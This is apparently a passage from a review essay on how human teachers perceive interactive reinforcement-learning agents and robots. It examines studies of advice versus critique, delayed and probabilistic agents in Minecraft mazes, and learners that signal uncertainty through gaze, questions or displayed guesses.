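*Characteristics that Influence Perceived Intelligence in AI Design* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) lists transparency among the design characteristics that influence how intelligent an agent seems. The comparison of the two agents does not establish this, because the researchers never varied transparency by itself. Neither agent had an added signal or display to explain its behaviour. Teachers rated transparency and intelligence on the same questionnaire, so they may have thought an agent intelligent because they could see how it used their words, or they may equally have rated it as transparent because they had already decided it was intelligent.

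The difference in actual performance could also explain the intelligence ratings. A teacher whose agent rescues the injured person after a minute has good reason to call it intelligent, whether or not she understands it. Krening and Feigh reply that participants did not mention training time or reward among their reasons. But that remark comes from an analysis of frustration, and a lay person is unlikely to explain her reasons in terms of average reward. When the teachers explained their intelligence ratings, some of those quoted did mention faster learning and completing the task.

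The type of instruction may also matter. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol et al., 2021) reports experiments on two other tasks in which evaluating a learner's behaviour was more mentally demanding and less usable than other ways of teaching, such as showing it what to do. A teacher who finds her own part difficult may give the agent a lower rating because of it. Critique also comes too late to prevent a mistake, since the teacher can only say "bad" after the agent has stepped into the radiation.

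Radiation World also removes the main advantage of critique. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that someone giving critique doesn't need to know the solution, only to recognise whether an action was correct. For example, a poor chess player can often see that a move lost the queen without being able to name a better one. But on a small map with a visible exit, everyone can name the next move, so a teacher limited to critique has to hold back something she knows. The experiment might have come out differently in a task where good actions are easier to recognise than to suggest.

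The two agents responded to the teacher differently in several ways. The advice agent reacted at once, did exactly what the teacher said, and carried on for several steps. The critique agent changed its behaviour only when it returned to the same square, and even then the critique only changed how likely it was to take an action. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the lower frustration with advice to its immediate effect. That is plausible, but teachers could just as well have been less frustrated because the agent was certain to obey or because they had to repeat instructions less often.

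The speech software may have added to the gap. Telling four short words apart is easier than transcribing any remark a person might make. A second program, which a team at Stanford had trained on film reviews, then classified the transcribed critique as positive or negative. An error at either stage would have made the critique agent seem to ignore or defy its teacher. Krening and Feigh do not report how often such errors occurred, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the speech software.

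The individual scores could show whether teachers whose two agents earned about the same reward still rated the advice agent as more intelligent, but few of the 24 teachers would have had such similar agents. A better approach is to keep the instruction the same and change only the agent's response, as the researchers did in a follow-up experiment with four versions of an advice agent.

Whether the teachers judged the agents accurately depends on what intelligence means. They gave the higher score to the agent that earned more reward, which is correct if intelligence means doing the task well. But Feigh and Krening stress that, unknown to the participants, both agents used the same learning algorithm. If intelligence means the ability to learn from experience, the teachers were wrong to score the agents differently.

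The teachers may also have given the agent credit for their own work. A teacher who says "down" and then "right" has supplied the whole route, which the agent has only stored. An equally obedient agent with a poor learning algorithm might well have earned the same score.

### The teacher's experience as a design goal

Krening and Feigh's main argument, that the teacher's experience is worth improving for its own sake, does not depend on their claim about transparency. People stop using a tool they dislike. An algorithm may learn quickly from a simulated teacher, which never gets frustrated, but it is of little use if real teachers lose patience with it. They want designers to plan for a good experience from the start, test the algorithm in simulation and then measure how people feel when they teach it.

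They compare a designer who relies on simulations alone to an engineer whose control system doesn't measure velocity and so may drive the machine dangerously fast. In the same way, an algorithm can improve on every measure its designer records while its teachers become more and more exasperated. The comparison is fair, and the experiment supports it to the extent that the agents left people with very different impressions. The evidence would have been stronger if people had preferred the agent that earned less reward. They preferred the one that earned more, so a designer who looked only at reward would have chosen the same agent.

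They also argue that any policy that earns plenty of reward will do if the aim is to train an agent quickly, but that even the policy that earns the most may be wrong if a person wants a job done her way. The 12-step route in the simulations scored two points less than the shortest one, but a teacher might prefer it because it avoids the radiation. An agent that kept drifting back to the shorter route would leave her feeling powerless. Georgia Tech's *How Will People Teach Robots in the Future?* quotes Feigh, who thinks designers have too seldom asked "How does the teacher want to teach?"

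This is a good argument for measuring frustration and letting people customise a machine, but a less convincing one for always putting advice first, because a satisfied teacher can still be wrong. The advice agent never checks its stored advice against the rewards it receives. If its teacher sends it on a pointless detour, it will repeat the detour on every attempt until she changes her mind, and she may think well of it for obeying. The critique agent would in time learn from its rewards to overrule her.

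This weakness hardly matters in Radiation World, because the teacher can see the whole map and is rarely wrong about the way to the exit. It could matter a good deal in tasks where she has only part of the information. Earlier work on the teacher's experience had used fully observable settings, so Srivastava and colleagues later compared four interaction methods in partially observable ones.

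## Experiments that varied how the learner responds to advice

The advice and critique agents differed in so many ways that it was unclear which difference had impressed the teachers. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Effect of Interaction Design on the Human Experience with Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave every agent the same kind of advice and varied only how the agent responded to it. Srivastava and colleagues then repeated the comparison in two mazes that teachers could only partly see. These teachers gave poor ratings to an agent that often ignored them. Among the agents that always obeyed, they found one clearest but rated a different one most intelligent.

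### Four responses to the same instruction

Each teacher trained four agents. The one-step agent moves one step in the advised direction, then goes back to choosing its own moves. The five-step agent keeps going for five steps unless new advice interrupts it, which resembles the gentle push in Newtonian Action Advice. The probabilistic agent follows advice only some of the time, and the delayed agent waits two seconds before it obeys.

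Suppose a teacher in one of the mazes wants to send an agent down a straight corridor of five squares, and the agent makes no progress by itself. The five-step agent needs one instruction and the one-step agent needs five. The delayed agent also needs five, and it spends ten seconds standing still. The probabilistic agent obeyed 60% of the time in the mazes, so if it takes one step per instruction, it needs about eight (5 ÷ 0.6). It has an 8% chance of obeying five times in a row, and the teacher can't predict which instruction will fail.

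### Results when the teacher could see everything

In the first experiment, 24 novices taught the agents by voice in a fully visible world with hazards. They gave the same one-word instructions as in the critique experiment and rated each agent on the same five 0-to-10 scales. They usually spent about four minutes and two to ten attempts on each agent.

The agent that followed each piece of advice for five steps gave people the best experience overall, according to slides by Feigh and Krening. The delayed agent, which differed only by a two-second wait, was the most frustrating and scored worst on immediacy, transparency and intelligence.

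As expected, the delayed agent scored low for immediacy, but it also scored low for transparency, even though it obeyed every instruction. During the delay, a teacher can't tell whether the speech recogniser has missed her word, so she may repeat it. Srivastava and colleagues found that the delayed agent received more advice than any of the others. Teachers may have been repeating instructions, but they might also have needed to give more advice to correct an agent that was always two seconds behind.

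The five-step agent earned more reward than the delayed and probabilistic agents, in less time and with less advice. Feigh and Krening conclude that people do worse with the agents they like least, so performance could again explain some of the difference in perceived intelligence. But it can't easily explain all of the difference, because teachers rated the five-step agent as more intelligent than the one-step agent, which earned the most reward of the four.

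### Results in two partly hidden mazes

Srivastava and colleagues expected these findings to change once the teacher no longer knew the whole map. They built mazes in the computer game Minecraft, where the agent had to find another character near the far end. The teacher saw the maze from above, at an angle that hid part of it, and also through the agent's eyes, and gave advice with the arrow keys. Twenty-four people taught all four agents in a maze without hazards (the dry maze), and 30 did so in a maze with water. An agent that stepped into the water failed the attempt and lost reward.

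How the agent responded to advice affected all five ratings in both mazes. The F values below compare the variation between the agents' average ratings with the variation among ratings of the same agent. F would be close to 1 if the way of responding made no difference. The percentages, calculated from F, are the share of the total variation in each rating that is associated with the choice of agent.

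| Rating | Dry maze: F | Share of variation | Water maze: F | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 26.66 | 43% | 17.97 | 32% |
| Transparency | 22.33 | 39% | 9.32 | 19% |
| Frustration | 27.62 | 44% | 9.34 | 19% |
| Response time | 21.92 | 39% | 10.61 | 22% |
| Performance | 16.37 | 32% | 9.64 | 20% |

These percentages are based on the assumption that the test treated each rating as coming from a different person. Srivastava and colleagues call it a repeated-measures test, which would account for the same people rating all four agents, but only the simpler test reproduces their p-values. For the dry maze, it does so only with 27 teachers, not the 24 they report. The simpler test probably understates the evidence, because it counts differences between strict and generous teachers as noise.

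The probabilistic agent scored worst on every rating and may account for nearly all of these effects. If the other three agents had tied in the water maze, a gap of 3.5 points between them and the probabilistic agent would have been enough to produce the whole effect on intelligence, and a gap of 3.1 points the whole effect on transparency.

Teachers had good reason to mark this agent down. It took more steps per attempt than the others and earned significantly less reward than each of them in both mazes. It was also harder to leave alone. In the dry maze, people gave less advice to agents they met in the second half of the session, perhaps because they were tired or bored, but the probabilistic agent was an exception. (The paper prints F = 0.25 for this effect of order, which must be a slip, since the other figures imply about 9.2.)

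An agent that ignores some advice isn't always a worse learner. In simulations for *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), agents that followed advice only a quarter of the time did much better than agents that always followed it when the advice was inconsistent, because they could ignore bad suggestions, but much worse when it was consistent. A teacher who can see only part of a maze will sometimes be wrong, so a less obedient agent could have had an advantage. The 60% agent's poor results suggest that these teachers were right often enough that obeying them helped.

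### The clearest agent and the most intelligent one

The next table shows which agent came top on each measure.

| Measure | Visible world | Dry maze | Water maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated transparency | Five-step | Five-step | Five-step |
| Rated intelligence | Five-step | One-step | One-step and delayed |
| Reward earned | One-step | One-step | One-step |

The top two rows match in the visible world but not in either maze, so teachers did not judge intelligence by how clearly they could see an agent use their advice alone. The delayed agent's intelligence rating was nearly as high as the one-step agent's in the dry maze and equal to it in the water maze, although both agents were less transparent than the five-step agent.

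A teacher might press "forward" and see the five-step agent walk past the opening she wanted it to take. She knows why it did that, so she can give it a high score for transparency and still think the move was stupid. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that teachers often pressed another key in the middle of a run to change the agent's direction. This would explain why the five-step agent received more advice than the one-step agent in the dry maze, even though taking five steps per instruction should have saved effort.

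The intelligence ratings in the mazes fit performance better than they fit transparency, since the one-step agent earned the most reward. But performance doesn't fully explain these ratings either. In the water maze, the delayed agent took much longer to train than the one-step agent and did somewhat worse overall, yet teachers considered it equally intelligent. Srivastava and colleagues think this is because it behaved the same way, only more slowly. If so, teachers were judging the agent's behavior more than its efficiency.

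The dissociation is uncertain. A large F value shows that at least one agent differed from the rest, and the probabilistic agent plainly did. It doesn't show that the one-step agent seemed more intelligent than the five-step agent, or that the five-step agent seemed clearer. Srivastava and colleagues discuss no direct test of either difference, and they describe the ratings of the three obedient agents in the mazes as very similar. Even if those three were equally clear, the same agent would have the highest clarity rating in both mazes one time in three by chance.

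The researchers could test the dissociation between transparency and perceived intelligence with the scores they already have. For each teacher, they would subtract the one-step agent's transparency score from the five-step agent's, do the same for intelligence, and check whether the first difference is reliably larger than the second. Until someone does this, the maze results are a good reason to doubt that more transparency always means more perceived intelligence, but they don't prove the dissociation.

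### Ratings after each agent and rankings at the end

Teachers rated each agent immediately after training it, and at the end of the session they ranked all four from most to least intelligent. In the dry maze, the one-step agent came first on both measures. In the water maze, the one-step and delayed agents got the highest individual ratings, but the five-step agent came first or close to first in the final ranking, as it had in the visible world.

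Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the five-step agent left a better overall impression once people had seen all four agents. A teacher rating her first agent has nothing to compare it with, so she may later change her mind about what deserves a 7. The five-step agent also needed the least advice in the water maze, and a teacher may appreciate the saved effort only after she has taught an agent that needs more.

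The two results could also differ even if no teacher changed her mind. Suppose that six teachers in ten rate the five-step agent 8 for intelligence and the one-step agent 7. The other four see the five-step agent walk into the water and rate it 4, but also rate the one-step agent 7. The one-step agent then has the higher average, 7.0 to 6.4, although six teachers in ten would rank the five-step agent above it. An agent that commits to five steps near water could well divide opinion like this, and Srivastava and colleagues found that ratings of performance varied more once there was a hazard.

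A designer's choice of method depends on whether the teacher will compare agents. Someone choosing between several agents is in much the same position as the participants when they ranked them. Someone teaching only one agent has nothing to compare it with, so the individual ratings are a better guide to what she will think. In both mazes, teachers explaining their rankings mentioned compliance with advice more often than anything else.

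### Other changes between the experiments

Srivastava and colleagues plot all three experiments side by side and describe a trend as the task becomes more complex, but the experiments differed in more than the teacher's view of the world.

| | Visible world | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| How teachers gave advice | Voice | Arrow keys |
| Learning program | Q-learning for all four agents | Newtonian Action Advice for the five-step agent, Feedback Arbitration for the others |
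| Delayed agent | Two-second wait, then five steps | Two-second wait, then one step |
| Probabilistic agent | Follows accepted advice for five steps | Follows advice 60% of the time |

The change from voice to keys matters most for the delayed agent. Speech recognition makes mistakes and takes time, so the two-second wait in the first experiment added to any delay from the software. A person who presses a key at least knows that she pressed it. The delayed agent in the mazes also stood still while it waited and then took only one step, so a late response could not take it far the wrong way.

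The change of learning program also affects comparisons within the mazes. Feedback Arbitration uses a neural network to estimate the value of each move. Advice, given by key press, goes into a queue and expires after a while. At each turn the program can make a random move to explore, take advice from the queue or follow its network. It sets its confidence in the network by comparing the current prediction error with the largest error so far. Confidence stayed low in the mazes, so the agents using this program generally took advice when there was any.

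Because Newtonian Action Advice stores what the teacher says, the five-step agent could remember instructions, unlike the other three. This could have made it seem clearer, because a teacher would see it do what she had taught it earlier, but also less intelligent, because it would repeat advice that had turned out to be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues also write that all four agents select actions in the same way, which seems to conflict with their description of two programs. If that description is right, the number of steps alone can't explain the difference between the five-step and one-step agents in the mazes.

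These objections don't apply to the comparison between the one-step and probabilistic agents in the mazes. Both used Feedback Arbitration and the arrow keys, and the main difference was that the probabilistic agent ignored about two instructions in five. People rated it as less intelligent and less transparent. It also performed worse, so it is unclear whether people rated it lower for disobeying them or for doing badly.

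The one-step and delayed agents can also still be compared, and a short wait did little harm to the ratings in the mazes. In the visible world, the five-step agent can be fairly compared with each of the other three because all four used the same learning program. Carrying on for several steps improved the teacher's experience there, and a wait made it much worse. The two mazes can also be compared, with some caution because different people taught in each. Teachers were much more frustrated and had to give more advice when there was water to avoid.

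### Whether a pause suits a harder task

The delayed agent was the worst in the visible world but nearly matched the best in the mazes, and it was the least frustrating in the water maze. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend a short delay when the teacher can see only part of the situation, so she has time to decide what the agent should do next. They add that people may expect a more intelligent agent to pause before it acts.

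The first explanation makes sense, but the pause can only help the teacher with her next decision, because the agent waits after she has given her advice. While it stands still, she can study the maze and prepare her next instruction. A one-step agent obeys at once and then starts making its own moves, so if the teacher hesitates when it is beside the water, it may wander in.

But the evidence that difficulty made the pause acceptable comes from comparing the mazes with the visible world, the comparison most affected by the other changes. People might have accepted the pause just as readily in the visible world if they had used arrow keys and the agent had taken one step at a time. To find out, researchers would need to give the same teachers the same delayed agent in two versions of a maze, one fully visible and one partly hidden.

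Moving the pause would help separate the two explanations. If teachers just need time, an agent that obeys at once and then stands still for two seconds should do as well as one that waits before obeying. If a pause makes the agent look thoughtful, it should raise the intelligence rating only when it comes between the advice and the move.

Pausing also has drawbacks that the ratings don't reflect. In the dry maze, the delayed agent performed about as well as the one-step agent and took the least time per attempt, even though it kept pausing. Srivastava and colleagues think this is because people gave it less advice, so it relied more on its own program. In the water maze, where people had to steer it around the hazard, it took much longer to train, although this was the maze where teachers liked the pause most.

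### Performance with and without the teacher

The researchers recorded reward, steps and time while people were still teaching, so the agent's figures again partly reflect the teacher's work.

*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) tests ways to make advice last and carry over to similar situations, with programs as advisers instead of people. One learner had to control a simulated four-legged body with some of the usual information missing. Its score fell from about 2,500 points per attempt with advice from a trained network to about 1,400 without advice.

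The one-step agent's lead in the mazes could shrink or disappear in the same way once its teacher stopped pressing keys. The five-step agent would still have its stored advice to follow, so it might then do better than the one-step agent. Teachers who rated the one-step agent as the most intelligent correctly identified the agent that did best under their guidance, but it may not have been the one that learned the most.

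## Experiments in which the learner signals its uncertainty or its errors

The agents in the maze experiments responded to advice in different ways, but none showed the teacher where it needed advice. Other researchers have built learners that do, by looking at objects, asking questions, shrugging or displaying a guess. Most of these researchers tested whether the signal improved the teaching, but few asked teachers how intelligent the learner seemed.

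### Looking before acting

Thomaz tried this in Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game. Sophie's program often has several actions to choose from. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that it keeps every action whose estimated value is within a set distance, β, of the highest and picks one at random. In the gaze version of the game, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before acting, so it looked for longer when it was less sure.

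Suppose β is 0.05 and the estimates for picking up the flour, the eggs and the spoon are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.20. Sophie looks at the flour and the eggs, and a teacher who prefers the flour can say so before Sophie acts. If the estimate for the flour later rises to 0.60, Sophie looks only at the flour, and the teacher doesn't need to state a preference.

According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers, people who saw Sophie's gaze gave it less guidance when it was more certain and more when it was uncertain. The gaze therefore shifted guidance to moments when it could make a difference. The experiment measured how people taught, not how intelligent they thought Sophie was.

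Some of the extra guidance may have come from the delay, because a longer look gives a teacher more time to step in, whether or not she understands what the look means. Unlike the delayed agent in the mazes, Sophie paused before choosing, when guidance could still change the move. An experimenter could separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the information in the look by making Sophie wait just as long while staring at the floor.

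A teacher also can't tell from Sophie's gaze whether she doesn't know what to do or rates several actions equally good. The bowl needs both flour and eggs, and either can go in first. A fully trained Sophie might therefore look from one to the other, and a teacher could take this for confusion.

### Choosing what to ask

A learner can also work out which example would teach it most, which computer scientists call active learning. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) built this into Simon, a humanoid robot with a movable head, two arms and coloured lights in its ears. In their example, a teacher wants to teach the word "red" using paper cutouts that differ in colour, shape and size.

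| Example | Teacher's label | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | Red | Red small circle; red and small; red circle; small circle; red; small; circle |
| Small green circle | Not red | Red small circle; red and small; red circle; red |
| Large red circle | Red | Red circle; red |
| Small red square | Red | Red |

To choose its next question, the program has each remaining rule vote on every shape on the table, +1 if the rule accepts the shape and −1 if it rejects it. The program then picks the shape whose average vote is closest to zero, because the rules disagree most about that shape.

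After the first example in the table, three of the seven rules accept a large red circle and four reject it, so the average is −1/7. Whichever answer the teacher gives, Simon can discard at least three rules. All seven rules reject a large green square, so when the teacher confirms that it isn't red, Simon learns nothing. (Chao and colleagues count 12 equally good questions after the second example and 16 after the third. Only 3 and 4 shapes actually split the vote evenly, because every remaining rule requires red.)

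Simon also uses this vote to set its confidence when the teacher tests it. Confidence is 1 if the rules all agree and 0 if they tie. This measure only accounts for rules that the program can express, so Simon could be certain but wrong if the teacher's idea of a house was "red or green on top".

De Greeff and Belpaeme (2015), in *Why Robots Should Be Social*, used a simpler calculation. Their robot, LightHead, learned to sort animals into categories such as insect and mammal. It described each animal by 16 features, compared the three animals on a screen with the categories it already had, and asked for the one furthest from any of them. This measures novelty, which is only a rough guide to what a learner needs, because a very odd mammal might be less useful than an ordinary animal on the border between two categories.

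Both robots ask about examples, but *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) also covers questions about features. After the small red circle, Simon could have asked "Does it have to be red?" Four of the seven rules require red and three don't, so the answer would be as informative as the best example. The question would also show the teacher exactly what the robot didn't know, which she would otherwise have to infer from its interest in a large red circle.

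### Signals that teachers misread

In the first Simon experiment, a pilot with nine teachers, the robot had to recognise pairs of shapes. A snowman, for example, was a small circle above a large one. There were 552 possible pairs. Teachers could label a pair or test Simon by asking, "Is this a snowman?"

Simon couldn't speak, so it used gestures to ask for a new example. It pointed at the piece it wanted to replace, looked at the group of shapes with the right size and form, and lit its ears in the right colour. It answered test questions by nodding or shaking its head, and it shrugged if it was not fully confident. With two of the nine teachers, Simon made no requests and never shrugged.

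Only two of the seven teachers who saw the requests worked out what they were, and one of them didn't until the third of four lessons. The other five interpreted them differently, for example thinking that Simon was pointing at a relevant shape or that red ears meant it was angry. They gathered that it needed more examples, but not which ones it needed.

| Teachers | Number | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
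|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the requests and understood them | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no requests or shrugs | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Saw the requests and misread them | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

Teachers who misread the gestures did worse than those who saw none. About 30% of their demonstrations taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16% for the other group. Chao and colleagues think the gestures made people believe the robot was keeping track of the lesson, so they stopped keeping track themselves. Teachers who saw no gestures knew they had to do this and worked through the shapes systematically.

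These groups are tiny, and Chao and colleagues say that none of the differences is statistically significant. They also sorted the teachers after the lessons by their understanding of the robot's ear signals, and people who can understand those signals may be better teachers anyway. The pilot did not include a rating of intelligence, but it did show that designers can't assume teachers will understand the signals a robot gives.

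Human teachers can misread even a simple signal. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 17 students taught a PR2, a large two-armed robot, to sort objects into bins. Whenever a student picked up an object, the robot looked at the bin where it expected the object to go. Nine students realised this, but the other eight thought it was watching what they picked up or nodding to show that it had understood.

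The robot learned better with the gaze than without it, but only from the nine students who understood the signal. The other eight misunderstood it but still rated the robot as more transparent with the gaze, reporting that it was easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. Their estimates of its knowledge were no more accurate. Every student taught without the gaze first, so these eight may have given higher ratings because they felt more at ease the second time.

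### Asking aloud and seeming intelligent

After the pilot, the researchers gave the robot, Simon, a voice. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) reports an experiment in which Simon asked questions such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" The experimenter also told teachers that Simon could make such requests and that they could ignore them. Twenty-four people each taught the robot four concepts, one with each style of questioning.

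| Style | When Simon asked a question |
|---|---|
| No questions | Never |
| Constant | After every example the teacher labelled |
| Occasional | After an example that taught it nothing, or when more than 80% of the possible pairs would teach it nothing |
| On request | When the teacher asked whether it had any questions |

At the end, teachers rated from 1 to 7 how intelligent the robot had seemed in each lesson. They rated it higher in the three lessons with questions than in the one without. Several explained that the questions were relevant or that Simon had thought of combinations they had forgotten. One called this "definitely a sign of more intelligence" than passive listening.

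This is direct evidence that a learner can seem more intelligent by revealing what it doesn't know. Simon's questions were unusually likely to make it look intelligent, though, because a request for a large pink circle suggests that the robot has compared the alternatives and found a specific gap in its knowledge. The result may therefore not extend to learners that express doubt without saying what it is about, for example by shrugging.

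The robot also learned more when it asked questions. Without them, only six of the 24 teachers conveyed their concept exactly, and Simon's accuracy was significantly lower than in the other lessons. Teachers could have rated it as more intelligent when it asked questions because it passed more of their tests. The comparison is weaker still because the lesson without questions always came first, when people had the least practice, and each style always went with the same concept, so an easier concept could have made the robot seem more intelligent. The teachers' comments about the questions are the best reason to think that the questions themselves mattered.

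The robot LightHead played 50 guessing rounds with each of 38 people. In each round, the person named the category of one of three pictured animals, and the robot guessed which animal they meant. With half of the people, LightHead first looked at the animal it had selected to learn about and made a remark such as "This one looks interesting". These people chose that animal 56% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The robot guessed right in 63% of rounds with this group and 57% with the group to which it expressed no preference (p = 0.03).

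When de Greeff and Belpaeme asked participants how smart the robot was, those who had heard its preferences rated it somewhat higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The difference came almost entirely from the women, who rated the robot as significantly smarter when it expressed a preference (p = 0.002), while the men did not (p = 0.67). De Greeff and Belpaeme could not explain this, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because there were only nine women in one group and eleven in the other.

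The women's robots also performed better when the robots expressed a preference, so the women may have been rating what they saw the robot achieve. The improvement is itself hard to interpret, because teachers who followed the robot's wishes more often did not get noticeably better results (r = 0.09). Teachers in the group whose LightHead expressed a preference also chose more fish and insects and fewer mammals than the other group. Since the robot's score came from the animals its teacher picked, one group may have given it an easier test.

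### Showing a guess instead of asking a question

A learner can reveal its doubts without asking for anything. Before they used the PR2, Huang and colleagues tested the method online with 87 people, who taught an on-screen character to sort objects from two rings into three bins. Objects from the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those from the outer ring in the bin of the same shape. When a teacher picked an object, the character moved towards the bin it predicted and announced its guess. It then saw the right answer.

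The program considers about a thousand possible sorting rules, θ, and holds a degree of belief in each, b(θ). To predict what the teacher will do with an object in situation s, it adds up the support that the rules give to each bin and picks the action â with the most. In the full version, the character's speed showed its confidence in this guess:

$$v = v_{\max}\int_\theta p(\hat{a}\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)\,d\theta$$

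Suppose the learner assigns 70% probability to "nearest bin" and 30% to "same shape", and assumes that teachers make no mistakes. The teacher picks up a circle that lies beside the square bin. The character heads for the square bin at 70% of its top speed. The teacher can see that the learner favors the wrong rule but isn't certain of it, so another example of the same sort would help.

Huang and colleagues gave different people different learners. One began with no preference among the rules, and another began with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. A third couldn't take shape into account, so no teacher could teach it the rule for the outer ring. Each person taught once without seeing the learner's guesses and then once while seeing them.

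| Learner | Teachers' estimates of what it had learned | How well it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | More accurate for both rules | No difference |
| Biased towards the nearest bin | No significant change | Better |
| Unable to use shape | More accurate for the outer ring | Worse |

The guesses rightly made people more confident that the learner with no initial preference had learned both rules, and less confident that the learner that couldn't use shape had learned the rule for the outer ring.

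The display always came in the second lesson, so practice could account for some of the improvement. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because practice in giving examples does not show a teacher which rules the learner has picked up. The learner that couldn't use shape probably did worse because teachers who saw its mistakes kept trying to correct them, giving it significantly more examples before they realised this was hopeless.

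Huang and colleagues did not ask how intelligent the learners seemed, which is a different judgement from how much a learner knows. The two judgements diverged in the second Simon experiment, where teachers estimated after each lesson what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly. Their estimates were too high when Simon asked no questions and too low, by a smaller margin, when it did. Yet they thought the robot was more intelligent when it asked questions.

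Teachers who overestimated Simon stopped too soon. Those who underestimated it kept teaching after it had identified the concept, so its questions did not save them significant time. Simon's questions showed teachers that it still had something to learn, but it had no good way to signal that it had finished.

### Undoing and admitting mistakes

Thomaz and colleagues noticed that about 70% of the rewards people gave Sophie were positive, even early on, when it was mostly doing the wrong thing. One of their explanations was that Sophie did not visibly react to negative rewards, so people felt ignored and stopped giving them. They proposed that Sophie respond to a negative reward by undoing what it had just done. For example, if a teacher disapproved when Sophie picked up the eggs, it would put them down again.

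CogSci Summaries reports that in a later experiment Sophie learned faster with the undo response, which also helped people feel that Sophie was not ignoring their negative rewards. This fits the comparison of advice with critique, where teachers gave poor ratings to an agent whose response to "bad" was nearly invisible. But undoing a mistake also returns the learner to where it was and lets it choose again, which could speed up learning even if the teacher never noticed the undo.

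A learner can also talk about its errors. After each guess, LightHead asked whether the guess was right, and expressed sadness in its words and face if it was wrong. LightHead did this with both groups, so the experiment can't show what effect this behavior had. The character in the online sorting task also acknowledged its mistakes, but only in the lessons where it displayed its guesses.

Isolating the effect of a spoken admission would require two robots that make the same mistakes at the same moments, only one of which mentions them. The admission could raise or lower trust. A robot that says "I put that in the wrong bin" shows that it can detect its own failures, which is a reason to rely on it, but it also draws attention to an error that the teacher might have missed. The admission should help most when the teacher has already seen the mistake, because then it doesn't reveal anything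 new to count against the robot.

### A signal taken from the learning process

In 2026, Hilpert and colleagues proposed the Insight signal, which is based on the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, and presented it as the artificial equivalent of an "Aha!" moment. It shows that the agent's estimates have just changed, whereas Sophie's gaze shows indecision about its next move.

In their simulations, the signal peaked repeatedly during the first 2,400 steps, before the agent's rewards had visibly improved. Once the agent had settled on a route, the peak moved from the exit towards the start over successive attempts, as the estimates for earlier moves caught up. They suggest that a teacher could use the signal to decide when to stop. When the signal is low, the lesson is over if the agent behaves well, but the agent needs more instruction if it behaves badly.

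The signal would be harder to read than this suggests. Breaking vases produced the largest average signal, which stayed high at those squares even late in training because, at the agent's learning rate, each accident corrects only a tenth of the error. Leaving aside any later rewards, the first broken vase produces an error of 1, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81. An agent that learns to avoid the vase after two or three accidents never brings the error close to zero, so each rare accident produces another strong signal.

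Hilpert and colleagues call this pattern "trauma-like", though they say the word shouldn't be taken literally. A teacher who saw the agent react so strongly late in the lesson might conclude that it had learned nothing about vases, even though it had learned enough to avoid them. Such a signal would also stay high wherever rewards depended on luck, because the agent would keep making prediction errors after there was nothing left to learn.

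Hilpert and colleagues tested the signal only in simulations, so there is no evidence about how it affects perceived intelligence or the accuracy of teachers' judgements. They warn that an emotional display might make people think the robot is more capable than it is.

### What a learner can lose by asking

Displaying doubt helped when teachers could tell what the learner was unsure of and were able to provide the missing information. But even the two teachers in the Simon pilot who understood the robot's requests were uneasy about who was leading the lesson. One was glad that Simon could work out what it needed, and he stopped keeping track of that himself. When it ran out of questions, he became sceptical, tested it repeatedly and added examples he thought were representative. Simon learned all four concepts perfectly, but about 12% of this teacher's demonstrations taught it nothing.

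The other thought the requests inefficient, because Simon only ever asked to change one of the two pieces. He sometimes wanted to "disobey" and sometimes gave in out of pity. But the teachers whose Simon asked nothing wished that it would ask questions or that they could find out what it didn't understand.

The later experiment tested whether a different balance would suit people better. Teachers found it easiest when the robot, Simon, asked questions constantly, and one said she "didn't have to think", but several felt they had only a minor part in the lesson. Teachers rated this style 4.46 on a scale from 1 (the teacher has complete control) to 7 (the robot has complete control). When they had to choose between occasional questions and questions on request, two thirds chose questions on request.

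However, teachers answered a larger share of Simon's questions in the constant style than in either of the others, in which it asked less often. Part of the reason is that Simon could only ask to change one piece at a time, so it sometimes had to request a pair it already understood on the way to one it didn't. These useless requests were more common in the two styles with fewer questions. Some teachers tested Simon on the pair it had requested and found that it already knew the answer. One said he could no longer be sure that it was asking for the right examples.

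That is the clearest case of a question lowering the teacher's opinion of the robot. He objected because the robot seemed unaware of what it already knew, not because it was ignorant. Overall intelligence ratings were still higher with questions than without, so a few bad questions did not cancel out the benefit, at least over a short lesson with a simple concept.

Showing confidence had a different drawback in the online sorting task, where the biased learner moved towards its guess at a speed that varied with its confidence. Teachers who saw a version that always moved at the same speed found it easier to know when to stop and were happier to teach it again. But they also tended to overestimate how well it had learned the rule for the outer ring, possibly because they thought it was always sure of itself. The speed of the PR2's head also showed its confidence, but almost none of the students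 noticed it.

After people saw the guesses of the learner that couldn't use shape, they were also less willing to keep teaching it. Their lower opinion of this learner was justified. Hiding the guesses might keep teachers happy, but they would go on believing that the learner had understood.

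## Experiments that add displays and explanations

Besides having a learner ask questions or make guesses, a designer can show information about it on a screen, such as a graph of its progress, its current estimates or its reasons for a decision, without changing its behaviour. Researchers who gave such displays to people who were teaching measured the effects on the teaching and sometimes on trust, but did not report how intelligent the learner seemed. The evidence on perceived intelligence comes from observers rather than teachers.

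### Two graphs above a game of Tetris

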